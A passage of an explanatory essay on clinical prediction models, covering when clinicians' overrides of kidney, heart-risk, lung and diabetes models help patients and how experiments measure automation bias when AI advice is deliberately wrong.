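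Some psychologists thought the problem ruled out using statistics for individuals. Meehl quotes Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Allport thought that each delinquent was certain to reoffend or certain not to, depending on the causes in his own life. Ten years later, the epidemiologist Bradford Hill took the opposite view, arguing that if every patient is unique, doctors can't learn from their own earlier patients either.

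Meehl ended up closer to Hill. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's contribution, covers his defence of applying group figures to single cases. Dawes, Faust and Meehl illustrate the point with Russian roulette. Someone who has to play once and can choose between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five has a very good reason to choose the first, even though the event is unique and the position of the bullets already fixes the outcome.

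That answers Allport but leaves open which group to use. Groups quickly shrink as they are defined more narrowly, which is a problem for the obvious choice, the narrowest group that fits the patient. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) grouped 2,893 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut by nine simple facts, such as whether the patient had liver disease. The patients fell into 669 groups, or about four per group on average, and most groups held only a handful.

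About 42% of the patients in the wider study had a bad outcome. If that were the true rate for a group of four patients, the observed rate would typically be off by about 25 percentage points through chance alone. In a group of 1,000, it would be off by about 1.6 points. A doctor who relies on memories of a few similar patients is exposed to the same kind of chance error as in the group of four, and probably remembers the unusual patients best.

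An extra fact about a patient is most useful when its effect is already known from other evidence. For example, physiology explains why a large amount of muscle raises creatinine, so a care team can be sure of the direction of the effect without data on many 50-year-old women who lift weights. The size of the effect in one such woman is much less certain. Measuring her filtration directly avoids most of this problem because the team no longer has to choose which group's average to apply to her.

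### When review does more good than harm

The argument about exceptions can be written as a condition. Suppose a care team reviews every output of a model for a premise that is sometimes false, and define:

- *q*: the share of patients for whom the premise fails
- *s*: the share of those patients whom the reviewer catches
- *f*: the share of the remaining patients whom the reviewer overrides by mistake
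- *B*: the benefit of a correct override
- *C*: the cost of a mistaken one

A fraction *qs* of all patients gets a correct override, and a fraction (1 − *q*)*f* gets a mistaken one. Compared with following the model every time, review helps on average if

$$q\,s\,B > (1-q)\,f\,C$$

In this illustrative example, a premise fails for 2% of patients, and a reviewer catches 60% of those failures. The reviewer also overrides the prediction for 5% of the other patients, and a mistaken override does as much harm as a correct one does good (*B* = *C*). In the right-hand column of the table, the same reviewer orders a confirmatory test before acting, which cuts mistaken overrides from 5% to 0.5%.

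| Per 10,000 patients | No test, *f* = 5% | With test, *f* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Premise fails | 200 | 200 |
| Correct overrides | 120 | 120 |
| Mistaken overrides | 490 | 49 |
| Net result, in units of *B* | −370 | +71 |

Without the test, review does net harm. The reviewer catches most of the failures and wrongly overrides the model for only one in twenty of the other patients, but there are so many of these patients that mistaken overrides outnumber correct ones by about four to one. With *s* at 60% and equal stakes, review does more good than harm only if *f* is below about 1.2%.

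A hospital could also apply the condition without knowing *q* or *s*. Review helps if the share of overrides that turn out to be correct exceeds *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *B* and *C* are equal, the threshold is one half, as with the clinician who had to be right about most exceptions. In the example, about 20% of overrides are correct without the test and about 71% with it. The threshold falls if missing a failure is much worse than a needless override. In the left-hand column, review would help if *B* were more than about 4.1 times *C*.

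Whether this reviewer does more good than harm depends on how often the premise fails in the clinic. If it fails for 20% of patients rather than 2%, perhaps because the clinic treats many athletes, the reviewer makes 1,200 correct overrides and 400 mistaken ones per 10,000 patients, even without a test. The reviewer breaks even at a failure rate of about 7.7%. This is a reason to focus review on patients who are likely to violate a premise. It also makes sense to focus on patients close to a decision threshold, because a correction that doesn't change the treatment brings little benefit. If a woman's eGFR is far above every cut-off, finding out that her true value is even higher makes little difference.

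A test could lower *f* from 5% to 0.5% by ruling out nine in ten of the reviewer's mistaken suspicions. Before testing, the reviewer would suspect a failure in 610 of every 10,000 patients, correctly in 120 and wrongly in 490. The test would reduce the mistaken overrides from 490 to 49. A real test would also miss some true failures. If it confirmed only 90% of them, correct overrides would fall from 120 to 108, and the net gain would shrink from 71 to 59.

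The condition leaves out the burden of the tests themselves. In the example, 610 tests produce a net gain of 71*B*, so the burden of each test has to be less than about 12% of the benefit of a correct override. A routine blood test probably meets this standard when the benefit is an earlier kidney transplant, but a test that delays an urgent caesarean almost certainly doesn't.

The calculation also assumes that the test's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's. A second equation that applies a similar correction for sex may agree with the first because both are wrong in the same way, and then it will miss failures that an independent test would catch. Selective testing can also lead to more mistaken overrides than the test's accuracy suggests. Suppose a transplant team orders a measured filtration rate only for patients whose estimates are slightly above 20, and accepts the first result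 below 20. Some of these results will be low by chance, and the team will override those patients' estimates by mistake.

Applying the condition to real clinicians requires values for *s* and *f* from studies in which researchers know when the model is wrong. Both values may depend on how the model presents its advice.

### What one patient can't reveal

A team can correct the result for one patient without learning whether the model's coefficient is right in general. The race coefficient in the 2009 kidney equation raised estimates by about 16%, from 18.6 to 21.5 for the man in the earlier example. Anyone can see this change by running the calculator twice, but it is much harder to tell which number is more accurate for people like him, because kidney estimates are imprecise for everyone.

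As noted earlier, the 2021 equation misses by over 30% in more than one patient in ten. This is consistent with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 20%. With errors of this size, an equation with no overall bias will still give an estimate at least 16% above the measured rate in about one patient in five. If the equation runs 16% too high for a group, this will happen in about half of that group's patients. A 16% gap in one patient is therefore only weak evidence about the coefficient.

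Averages behave differently, because random errors in opposite directions cancel. The standard deviation of an average is the individual figure divided by the square root of the number of patients:

| Patients measured | Random error in the average | A 16% bias is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2% | 8 |
| 2,500 | 0.4% | 40 |

With 2,500 patients, even the 4% bias that remains in the 2021 equation would be ten times the random error. With 100 patients, it would be only twice the random error, which is borderline.

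This only works if somebody has measured filtration in these patients by a method that doesn't rely on the same assumption about muscle. Comparing the estimates with those from another creatinine equation wouldn't test that assumption, however many patients were in the data. Somebody also has to split the results by the right group. If the record lists only M or F, an error that affects transgender men on testosterone will be hidden in the average for men or for women.

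### Do doctors know something the model lacks?

The condition for helpful overrides assumes that reviewers have some relevant information. Comparing their accuracy with the model's is a poor way to find out whether they do. Suppose a patient's true result is the sum of two parts, one in the record worth +3 or −3, and one visible only to the doctor worth +1 or −1. A model that uses the record predicts +3 or −3 and is always off by 1. A doctor who sees both parts but counts each as +1 or −1 is always off by 2. The doctor's predictions are worse for every patient, yet someone with both predictions could work out the hidden part and get the exact answer.

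Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give a more general version of this example and a test for such hidden information. It works as follows:

1. Find pairs of patients who are identical on every input the model uses.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' decisions about the two patients.
3. Count the errors in the swapped data, and repeat the whole procedure many times.
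4. Compare these counts with the number of errors the doctors really made.

If the doctors' decisions reflect only the model's inputs plus some inconsistency, swapping decisions should not systematically change the number of errors. If the real decisions have fewer errors than nearly all the swapped versions, the doctors were telling apart patients with the same model inputs.

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three US hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The standard tool is the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts, including sex, blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood). Sex is included because the score converts haemoglobin into points differently for men and women. The researchers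 counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as a mistake if the patient died or had to return to hospital within 30 days.

| Rule | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
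| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors were less accurate than all three of these rules by the usual measure, but they still had information that the score lacked. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair would have added errors in 42 pairs, removed them in only 2, and left the number of errors unchanged in the rest. If the doctors had no extra information, a swap would be equally likely to add or remove errors in each of those 44 pairs, and a split this lopsided would be extremely unlikely. Alur and colleagues mention that a doctor might ask about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't included in the score.

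Patients can only have an urgent procedure in hospital if someone admits them, so admission itself might lead to some of the outcomes that make it look correct. The researchers reduce this weakness in the result but may not remove it. At these hospitals a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, and the data include patients who went home and came back. The test also can't show which information the doctors used. They may have asked about medicines and never questioned what the score assumes about sex and haemoglobin.

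To choose which patients' decisions to leave to doctors, a hospital needs to know for which patients the doctors add information. The 669 groups in the 2024 paper were too small to show this, so Alur and colleagues merged them into seven larger groups. Within each larger group, a family of simple prediction rules could barely separate high-risk from low-risk patients any further. The doctors' decisions still correlated with outcomes within these groups, but adding those decisions to the predictions did not significantly reduce the average error across all patients.

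The researchers then considered policies that use a fixed rule for some groups and leave the others to the doctors. One policy left a single group to the doctors and automated 86% of decisions. It caught 97.4% of bad outcomes and admitted 53.6% of the patients who had none. The doctors admitted 77.0% of those patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 2 does nearly as well as the policy, catching about 97% of bad outcomes and admitting about 57% of the patients who had none. Neither policy meets the guideline standard of catching at least 99% of bad outcomes.

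Experts can sometimes improve on an algorithm's predictions even without extra facts. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) compared radiologists with eight algorithms on 500 chest X-rays. Both saw only the image. The radiologists were no better overall at detecting atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung. But all eight algorithms marked 148 of the images (29.6%) as positive, and within this group one radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients who didn't have the condition and missed 16.0% of those who did.

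The radiologist was more accurate than every algorithm on these images, by the researchers' measure. Whether patients would be better off depends on the override condition, with *s* = 42.9% and *f* = 16.0%. If a missed collapse and a false alarm are equally bad, the radiologist's review helps when more than about 27% of the patients the algorithms flag have no collapse. If a missed collapse is three times as bad, that threshold rises to about 53%.

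## Patient data: which assumptions a second measurement can test

A reviewer who is often wrong about a model can still help patients if a confirmatory test catches most of the mistakes. Whether such a test exists depends on the assumption. Two kinds of study help identify which assumptions have one. Some compare a model's output with a direct measurement, and others rerun the model with one entry changed.

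### Kidney estimates against measured filtration

When the CKD-EPI researchers refitted their equation without race, they also compared the old and new versions with measured filtration. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, used 4,050 people from 12 studies, 579 of them Black, as a separate validation sample. The median errors, in millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres, were:

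| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine, with race coefficient | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 creatinine, coefficient left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 creatinine, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| Older creatinine and cystatin C, with race | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high |

The race coefficient was too large in this sample, but leaving it out made the estimates for Black participants worse. Relative to measured filtration, their estimates were 3.2 points higher than other people's with the coefficient and 7.6 points lower without it. On these figures, about 70% of the original adjustment would have made the two groups' errors equal. Some of the error may come from differences in how the studies measured filtration. Allowing for those differences removed the 2009 equation's bias for Black participants and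 made its estimates too low for everyone else. The gap between the groups stayed the same, and the data don't explain it.

Refitting the equation didn't close the 7.6-point gap either. Inker and colleagues varied the share of Black participants in the development data from 0 to 100%, which changed each group's error but not the difference between them. As long as the equation uses only creatinine, age and sex, a more diverse sample, which is often the remedy for a failed coverage premise, would only change how the error is divided between the two groups.

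The size of the error also varies from study to study. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, found average errors for Black participants that ranged from 9.6 points too high to 12.3 too low, depending on the study and equation. The largest overestimate came from an equation that includes cystatin C. *Histological and clinical phenotypes of diabetic kidney disease* reports that, in a British group of patients with the disease, the 2021 equation's estimates were 7.6 points too low for Black patients and 7.5 too high for South Asian patients. The American data put South Asian patients in the "non-Black" group, whose average could easily hide an error like this.

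A lower estimate of kidney function may help a patient get a kidney transplant sooner, but it isn't always safer, because it can also lead doctors to reduce or withhold a drug that the kidneys clear. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation by Casal and colleagues with 340 Black patients and ten cancer drugs. Removing the race coefficient changed the recommendation for up to 18% of patients, depending on the drug.

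### What cystatin C adds

Care teams usually measure cystatin C to check the assumption that a patient has an average amount of muscle. In *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, Lamb, Barratt and colleagues (2026) measured filtration rates in 1,167 adults in England with moderate kidney disease. The 2021 creatinine equation gave an estimate within 30% of the measured rate for 88.0% of these adults, compared with 94.9% for the equation that uses both creatinine and cystatin C.

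A cystatin C test costs about £3.80, compared with £0.43 for creatinine. Testing everyone for cystatin C would prevent about 7 large errors per 100 patients, at a laboratory cost of roughly £55 per error prevented.

But the second test can also be inaccurate. The cystatin C assay that Lamb's team used read too high, which made the filtration estimates too low. Before the researchers corrected for this, only 72.5% of the estimates from cystatin C alone were within 30% of the measured rate, compared with 89.5% afterwards. They worked out the correction by running 106 samples on another manufacturer's machine, and they note that most hospital laboratories can't do this. A transplant team that used the uncorrected assay to check estimates just above 20 would put some patients below the threshold by mistake.

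How well cystatin C works also depends on the patients. *Clinical factors associated with biased estimation of glomerular filtration rate* found almost no bias in the cystatin C equation among 2,637 patients, while the 2021 creatinine equation overestimated filtration by about 12% in a larger group of 3,838. But in people who had offered to donate a kidney, *Measuring or estimating glomerular filtration rate in potential kidney donors* found that cystatin C estimates tracked measured filtration less closely than creatinine estimates did. The 2021 equation that uses both markers overestimated filtration by 13.9 points on average. Weaker correlations are expected in potential donors because they are mostly healthy and their filtration rates vary less, but this doesn't explain the overestimate.

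The two markers sometimes disagree. In *Comparison of Creatinine-, Cystatin C-, and Combined Creatinine–Cystatin C-Based Equations*, the three equations in the title put 44 of 435 patients in conflicting categories of kidney function. Sixteen of the 44 had chronic kidney disease. The combined equation fitted the clinical diagnosis in all 16, while creatinine alone had overestimated kidney function in 10. Cystatin C can also be misleading, because inflammation, obesity, smoking and steroid treatment may all affect it. A team with two conflicting results has to work out which marker this patient's condition is more likely to distort. This is probably creatinine for a bodybuilder and cystatin C for someone on high-dose steroids.

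Measuring filtration directly avoids most of these difficulties. In Lamb's study this took an injection and three blood samples over four hours. Some experts recommend seven hours, but the length of the four-hour appointment was already a major reason people declined to take part. The measurements showed that a stable estimate can be wrong. Everyone in the study had had an eGFR between 30 and 59 for at least three months, but 281 of the 1,167 had a measured rate outside that range. A care team usually has time for a four-hour test before registering someone for a transplant or starting planned chemotherapy. In an emergency, it may not even have time to wait for a cystatin C result.

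### The sex entry for transgender patients

For a transgender patient, the record premise and the average premise can both fail. *Transgender Person and Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for HIV* reports on a patient recorded as female at birth whose current gender is male. His eGFR was 52 with "female" entered and 69 with "male", and his access to HIV-prevention drugs depended on which result his doctors accepted. An eGFR that stays below 60 is a standard sign of chronic kidney disease. Two other kidney equations also put him above or below 60 depending on the sex entered.

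Testosterone makes the choice of sex entered in the eGFR calculation more important over time. *Effects of gender affirming hormone therapy with testosterone on renal function*, a meta-analysis, has data on 407 people after a year of treatment. Their average eGFR fell by 17 points with "female" entered and by less than one with "male" entered. A real loss of 17 points in a year would be alarming, but the researchers think it more likely that the patients were producing more creatinine.

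Cystatin C should help to settle this, but hormones seem to affect it too. *Embracing sex-specific differences in engineered kidney models for enhanced biological understanding* cites a study that calculated eGFR from cystatin C, using an equation with no sex term. The study linked masculinising treatment to a fall in eGFR of about 6 points and feminising treatment to a rise of about 7. Either hormones change cystatin C levels for reasons unrelated to the kidneys, or they slightly change filtration itself. Measuring filtration can distinguish these explanations, which another blood marker can't easily do.

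In *Response to “Assessment of Renal Function in Transgender Patients With Kidney Disease”*, Collister, Saad and colleagues (2021) agree that doctors need to measure a patient's kidney filtration rate when a decision depends on knowing it accurately, but say this isn't feasible at every visit. They also warn that 24-hour urine collections are often inaccurate, even in specialist hospitals. This is a problem for transplant teams that use a collection to replace a doubtful estimate.

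A team can first run the eGFR equation twice, once with the patient's sex entered as M and once as F, which takes a minute and costs nothing. *Approach to Interpreting Common Laboratory Pathology Tests in Transgender Individuals* reports that the two results differ by about 30 points when eGFR is above 90 and by about 4 points when it is below 30. If both results fall well on the same side of the relevant cut-off, the team can treat the patient without deciding which letter is right. If they fall on opposite sides, the patient needs a better measurement.

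### Heart-risk calculators

Heart-risk calculators have the same two-option field. The Pooled Cohort Equations, which US primary care doctors have used widely, estimate the chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Guidelines suggest considering a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, when the risk reaches 7.5%. Poteat, Rich and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimation for Transgender and Gender-Diverse Patients*, ran the calculator three times for 101 transgender women with HIV, all of them Black or Latina:

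- With everyone entered as male, 31% reached the threshold.
- With everyone entered as female, 18% did.
- With "female" entered only for women currently taking hormones, 22% did.

(A medical student's essay on KevinMD gives the first figure as 35%, which appears to be a mistake.)

A second paper from the same project, Poteat, Lett and colleagues (2023), *Effects of Race and Gender Classifications on Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates*, varied both the race and sex entries for 78 of the Black participants. The share who qualified for a statin ranged from 30.8% with "Black" and "male" entered to 14.1% with "white" and "female". Changing either entry alone from "Black" and "male" lowered the share to 20.5%. With race left as "Black", switching between male and female changed the advice for only about 13% of the women.

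Neither paper followed the women to see who had a heart attack or stroke, so the results can't show which entry is most accurate. *Transgender persons receiving gender-affirming hormone therapy* (van Zijverden, Thijs and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. It compared 2,714 transgender women and 1,617 transgender men in the Netherlands with the general population, adjusting for age, calendar year and socioeconomic status. Transgender women had half as many heart attacks as men and about 1.3 times as many as women, though the difference from women could be due to chance. Transgender men had 4.2 times as many as women and about 1.5 times as many as men, though the difference from men could also be due to chance.

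The sex entry that matches a person's hormones seems more accurate for heart attacks, but the data on strokes in transgender women fit either entry. Because the calculator gives a single figure for both kinds of event, neither entry may be right for the total.

The Dutch results are hard to apply to one patient. They are based on only 31 heart attacks in transgender women and 25 in transgender men. The researchers also didn't match people on cholesterol or blood pressure, which hormones can change and which the calculator takes as separate inputs. If oestrogen has already improved a woman's cholesterol, entering "female" as well might count part of the benefit twice. HIV also raises the risk of heart disease, so for the women in Poteat's studies, the coverage premise may be a bigger problem than which sex is entered.

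No test can confirm a ten-year risk before the ten years are up. A scan for calcium in the coronary arteries can show whether disease has started, which may help the team decide about a statin, but it can't show which sex entry gives the better-calibrated estimate. That takes long-term data on many transgender patients, and *Changes in cardiometabolic risk factors in transmasculine individuals over 10 years* reports that no heart-risk score is known to have been validated in this population.

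Newer equations only partly help. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* describes a 2023 replacement called PREVENT, which drops race and can include a measure of deprivation for the patient's postal area. But PREVENT still has separate equations for men and women, and *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* lists eGFR among the inputs. If the eGFR is calculated from creatinine, a doubtful sex entry affects both the eGFR and the choice of PREVENT equation.

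### Lung tests and the meaning of "normal"

A spirometer measures how much air a patient can blow out, so the team starts with a direct measurement. The assumption about race enters when software compares the result with a reference value for a healthy person. Horsfall and colleagues trace the modern adjustment to a 1974 study of asbestos workers that found 13% lower lung function in Black workers than in white workers, without properly accounting for social and environmental causes. Manufacturers built versions of this difference into their machines.

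Suppose a patient blows out 3 litres and the reference is 4 litres, so the result is 75% of normal. If the software lowers the reference by 13% because the patient is Black, the same breath counts as 86%. With a cut-off of 80%, the patient would appear to have a lung problem only without the race adjustment.

In 2023, the European Respiratory Society and the American Thoracic Society endorsed new references that average across racial groups. Horsfall and colleagues summarise estimates of the effects in the United States. Black and Asian candidates would wait 4.3 days less for a lung transplant, and Hispanic and white candidates would wait 1.1 days more. Twice as many Black adults would qualify for compensation for lung impairment, and 25% fewer white adults would. But more Black applicants would fail the lung tests for jobs such as firefighting. When researchers gave surgeons hypothetical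 cases of lung cancer, the new references cut referrals of Black patients for surgery from 79% to 53%.

These results come mostly from models and hypothetical cases, so the real effects may differ. The result about surgery is still worrying, because changing the reference doesn't change the patients' lungs. Surgeons need to know whether a patient will have enough lung function left after the operation, and a percentage of other people's normal value is an indirect way to find out.

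This is a problem with the target premise. A reference based on race shows whether a patient is typical of a group, while the doctor usually wants to know whether the patient's lungs are healthy. If pollution or poverty has damaged many people's lungs in that group, a typical result may not be a healthy one. Neither a repeat test nor a more accurate spirometer can settle this. For one patient, the team can easily look at the volume in litres and at both percentages before making any decision. Researchers have to follow many patients to find out which reference better predicts illness.

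### When including race improves prediction

In two other studies, leaving race out of a model would have reduced screening for some of the groups that race-free models are often meant to protect.

In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Family history is a known risk factor for the disease. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know theirs (7.2% against 4.4%), although a slightly higher share of them developed the cancer within ten years.

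White participants who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of cancer of those who did not. Among Black participants, the odds ratio was 0.98, so reported family history did not appear to help predict risk. A model without race used a single odds ratio of 1.26 for everyone, and it underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. When Zink and colleagues added race and allowed the effect of family history to differ by race, calibration improved in both groups, and the Black share of the higher-risk half of participants rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. The model's ability to rank patients by risk hardly changed.

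The researchers attribute the result to a false assumption that the family history record is accurate. An entry of "no family history" may only mean that nobody asked, or that the patient's relatives were never diagnosed. This probably explains only part of the result. In the model that includes race, Black participants with no reported family history had 1.38 times the odds of similar white participants. Even if every Black participant who answered "don't know" had an affected relative, and this raised their odds by 80%, as it did for white participants in that model, the average odds among Black participants with no reported history would rise by only about 6%. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that access to care, screening and environment probably also contribute. The race term improves the prediction, but it stands in for several factors.

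A care team can take a few minutes to ask the patient about relatives again, but this won't help if the patient doesn't know. The pattern remained when the researchers treated "don't know" as a separate answer. Screening would settle whether the patient has cancer now, but the model is supposed to help decide who gets screened. A team that sees only the patients the model has selected can't correct the model's mistakes about the others.

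Diabetes raises a similar issue. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used survey data on about 18,000 Americans to estimate diabetes risk from age and body mass index, with and without race and ethnicity. They assumed that screening is worthwhile when the risk is above 1.5%. Screening based on the model without race and ethnicity would have missed nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit, and included about 9% of white patients for whom the burden outweighed the benefit.

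One of their examples is a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5. The model without race gives a risk of 1.15%, so the patient isn't screened, but the observed rate among similar Asian patients is close to 2%. Here the model *without* race makes the false assumption, which is again the average premise. It applies the average relation between weight and diabetes to someone from a group in which diabetes develops at lower weights.

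However, the benefit for each patient is small. Among 1,000 people with a 2% risk, screening would find about 20 cases. A threshold of 1.5% implies that the burden of 1,000 tests is as bad as missing 15 cases, so the net gain is equivalent to finding about 5 cases. Patients whose recommendation changes tend to be close to the threshold, where the decision matters least. Manski's argument for using race can still be right, but changing a large share of recommendations can improve health only modestly.

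A blood test can check for diabetes directly, at the price of the test and perhaps some time off work. A doctor who suspects that the model underestimates an Asian patient's risk can simply order one. For the other assumptions, the options vary a good deal:

| Assumption | Kind of premise | Second measurement | Cost | In time for the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has typical muscle (eGFR) | Average | Cystatin C or measured filtration | £3.80, or about four hours | Usually, but not in emergencies |
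| Sex entry fits a transgender patient (eGFR) | Record and average | Measured filtration; cystatin C is less reliable here | As above | Usually, but not at every visit |
| Sex entry fits a transgender patient (heart risk) | Record, average and coverage | None for ten-year risk; compare both entries | A minute | The comparison is, the outcome isn't |
| Typical lungs for a group are healthy lungs | Target | None that settles it; compare litres and both references | Almost nothing | The comparison is |
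| "No family history" means no affected relatives | Record | Ask again, or screen for cancer | Minutes, or a screening test | Yes, if the patient knows or is offered screening |
| Diabetes risk at a given age and weight is the same in every group | Average | Blood test | A test and the patient's time | Yes, if someone orders it |

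## Experiments: do clinicians notice when a model is wrong about a patient?

A cystatin C test can correct a kidney estimate only if someone doubts the estimate enough to order the test. Researchers study how often clinicians have such doubts through vignette experiments. They ask clinicians to judge written or filmed cases, and randomly vary the advice or the description of the patient. Because the researchers know which advice is wrong, they can measure how often clinicians catch errors and how often they reject good advice (*s* and *f* in the override condition), but most studies report only overall accuracy.

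### A pneumonia score based on age

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians notice when a model relies on the wrong trait. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine cases of acute respiratory failure. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient could have more than one.

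According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases came without a model, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six cases with predictions used an ordinary model, and the other three used a model that the researchers had biased on purpose.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that tested whether clinicians notice when a pneumonia model is wrong. Researchers trained a model to predict a patient's age from an X-ray, then presented its output to clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia. Patients aged 80 or over got a high pneumonia score whatever the state of their lungs. As an explanation of each prediction, half the clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray the model had used most. For the biased model, the heatmap marked features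 such as bone density, which changes with age.

Without a model, 73.0% of the clinicians' judgements were correct. With one, the figures were:

| | No heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The plausible effect of heatmaps ranges from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Heatmaps may reduce the harm from biased predictions somewhat, but they clearly don't eliminate it.

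Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the heatmaps to be obvious and was surprised that clinicians still relied on the predictions. A heatmap shows only which parts of an image influenced the model's prediction. The clinician has to notice that the bright areas lie outside the lungs, realise that a pneumonia model shouldn't depend on them, and disregard the score. A heatmap that highlights bones doesn't identify age as the basis for the prediction. The experiment can't show which of these steps failed. The participants treated patients on hospital wards, and the researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might have understood the heatmaps better.

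This error was demographic, and the cases contained evidence against it. Clinicians without a model got almost three in four judgements right from the same kinds of information. Most of the drop in accuracy came from diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have, which for pneumonia could mean needless antibiotics. Physician's Weekly (2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that clinicians "may not be able to serve as a backstop against flawed AI".

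A model that researchers have deliberately broken might mislead people in unusual ways, so it helps to have a similar experiment with a model's ordinary mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians cases based on 45 real patients with respiratory failure. For conditions where the model was nearly always wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time on their own and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. The wrong predictions therefore spoiled about a fifth of the decisions that clinicians would otherwise have got right. They led to more needless treatment and also to more missed treatment. (Hiding these predictions brought accuracy only part of the way back, to 55%.)

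The model used demographic variables along with the X-ray, laboratory results and vital signs, but the researchers didn't sort its mistakes by cause. Some may have come from assumptions about age or sex, and others from an unclear X-ray. The 62% also shows that clinicians make many mistakes on the patients a model gets wrong, even without advice to mislead them.

### Wrong advice with reasons attached

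A language model can produce a written explanation, which should be easier to check against a patient's notes than a heatmap. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026), a trial by Ihsan Qazi's team in Lahore, tested whether doctors make that check. According to the abstract, all 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the team had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

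*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The recommended diagnosis was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. The recommendation cited results from an electrical muscle test, but the doctors had never received any such results.

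Doctors given accurate advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. The share of correct leading diagnoses was 90.5% with accurate advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

The reasoning score mostly reflects whether the doctor reached the right answer. The best leading diagnosis earned 18 points, while each plausible alternative or correct supporting finding earned one, according to the trial's registration (MedPath, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*).

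The averages probably understate the harm from a single wrong recommendation, because they appear to cover all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted loss on the cases with errors was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among doctors who read the bad advice was probably larger.

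As far as the published descriptions show, these errors were not demographic. According to the registration, the team meant them to be subtle but identifiable by trained doctors, and in the myasthenia case the doctors had the facts they needed to spot the error. As Bihorac notes, the trial can't show how much the course helped because everyone took it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests a change in how doctors receive the advice.

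Experience with the type of case seems to help clinicians notice when a model is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each gap may reflect help from the correct suggestions, because neither figure is for readings done without suggestions. Still, even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, although they could see the images.

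Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a similar pattern among nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors. They used an AI tool for skin conditions, and the tool explained its reasoning in plain language. When the tool was wrong, it swayed people with more clinical training much less, but it still swayed them somewhat.

### Errors that no single patient reveals

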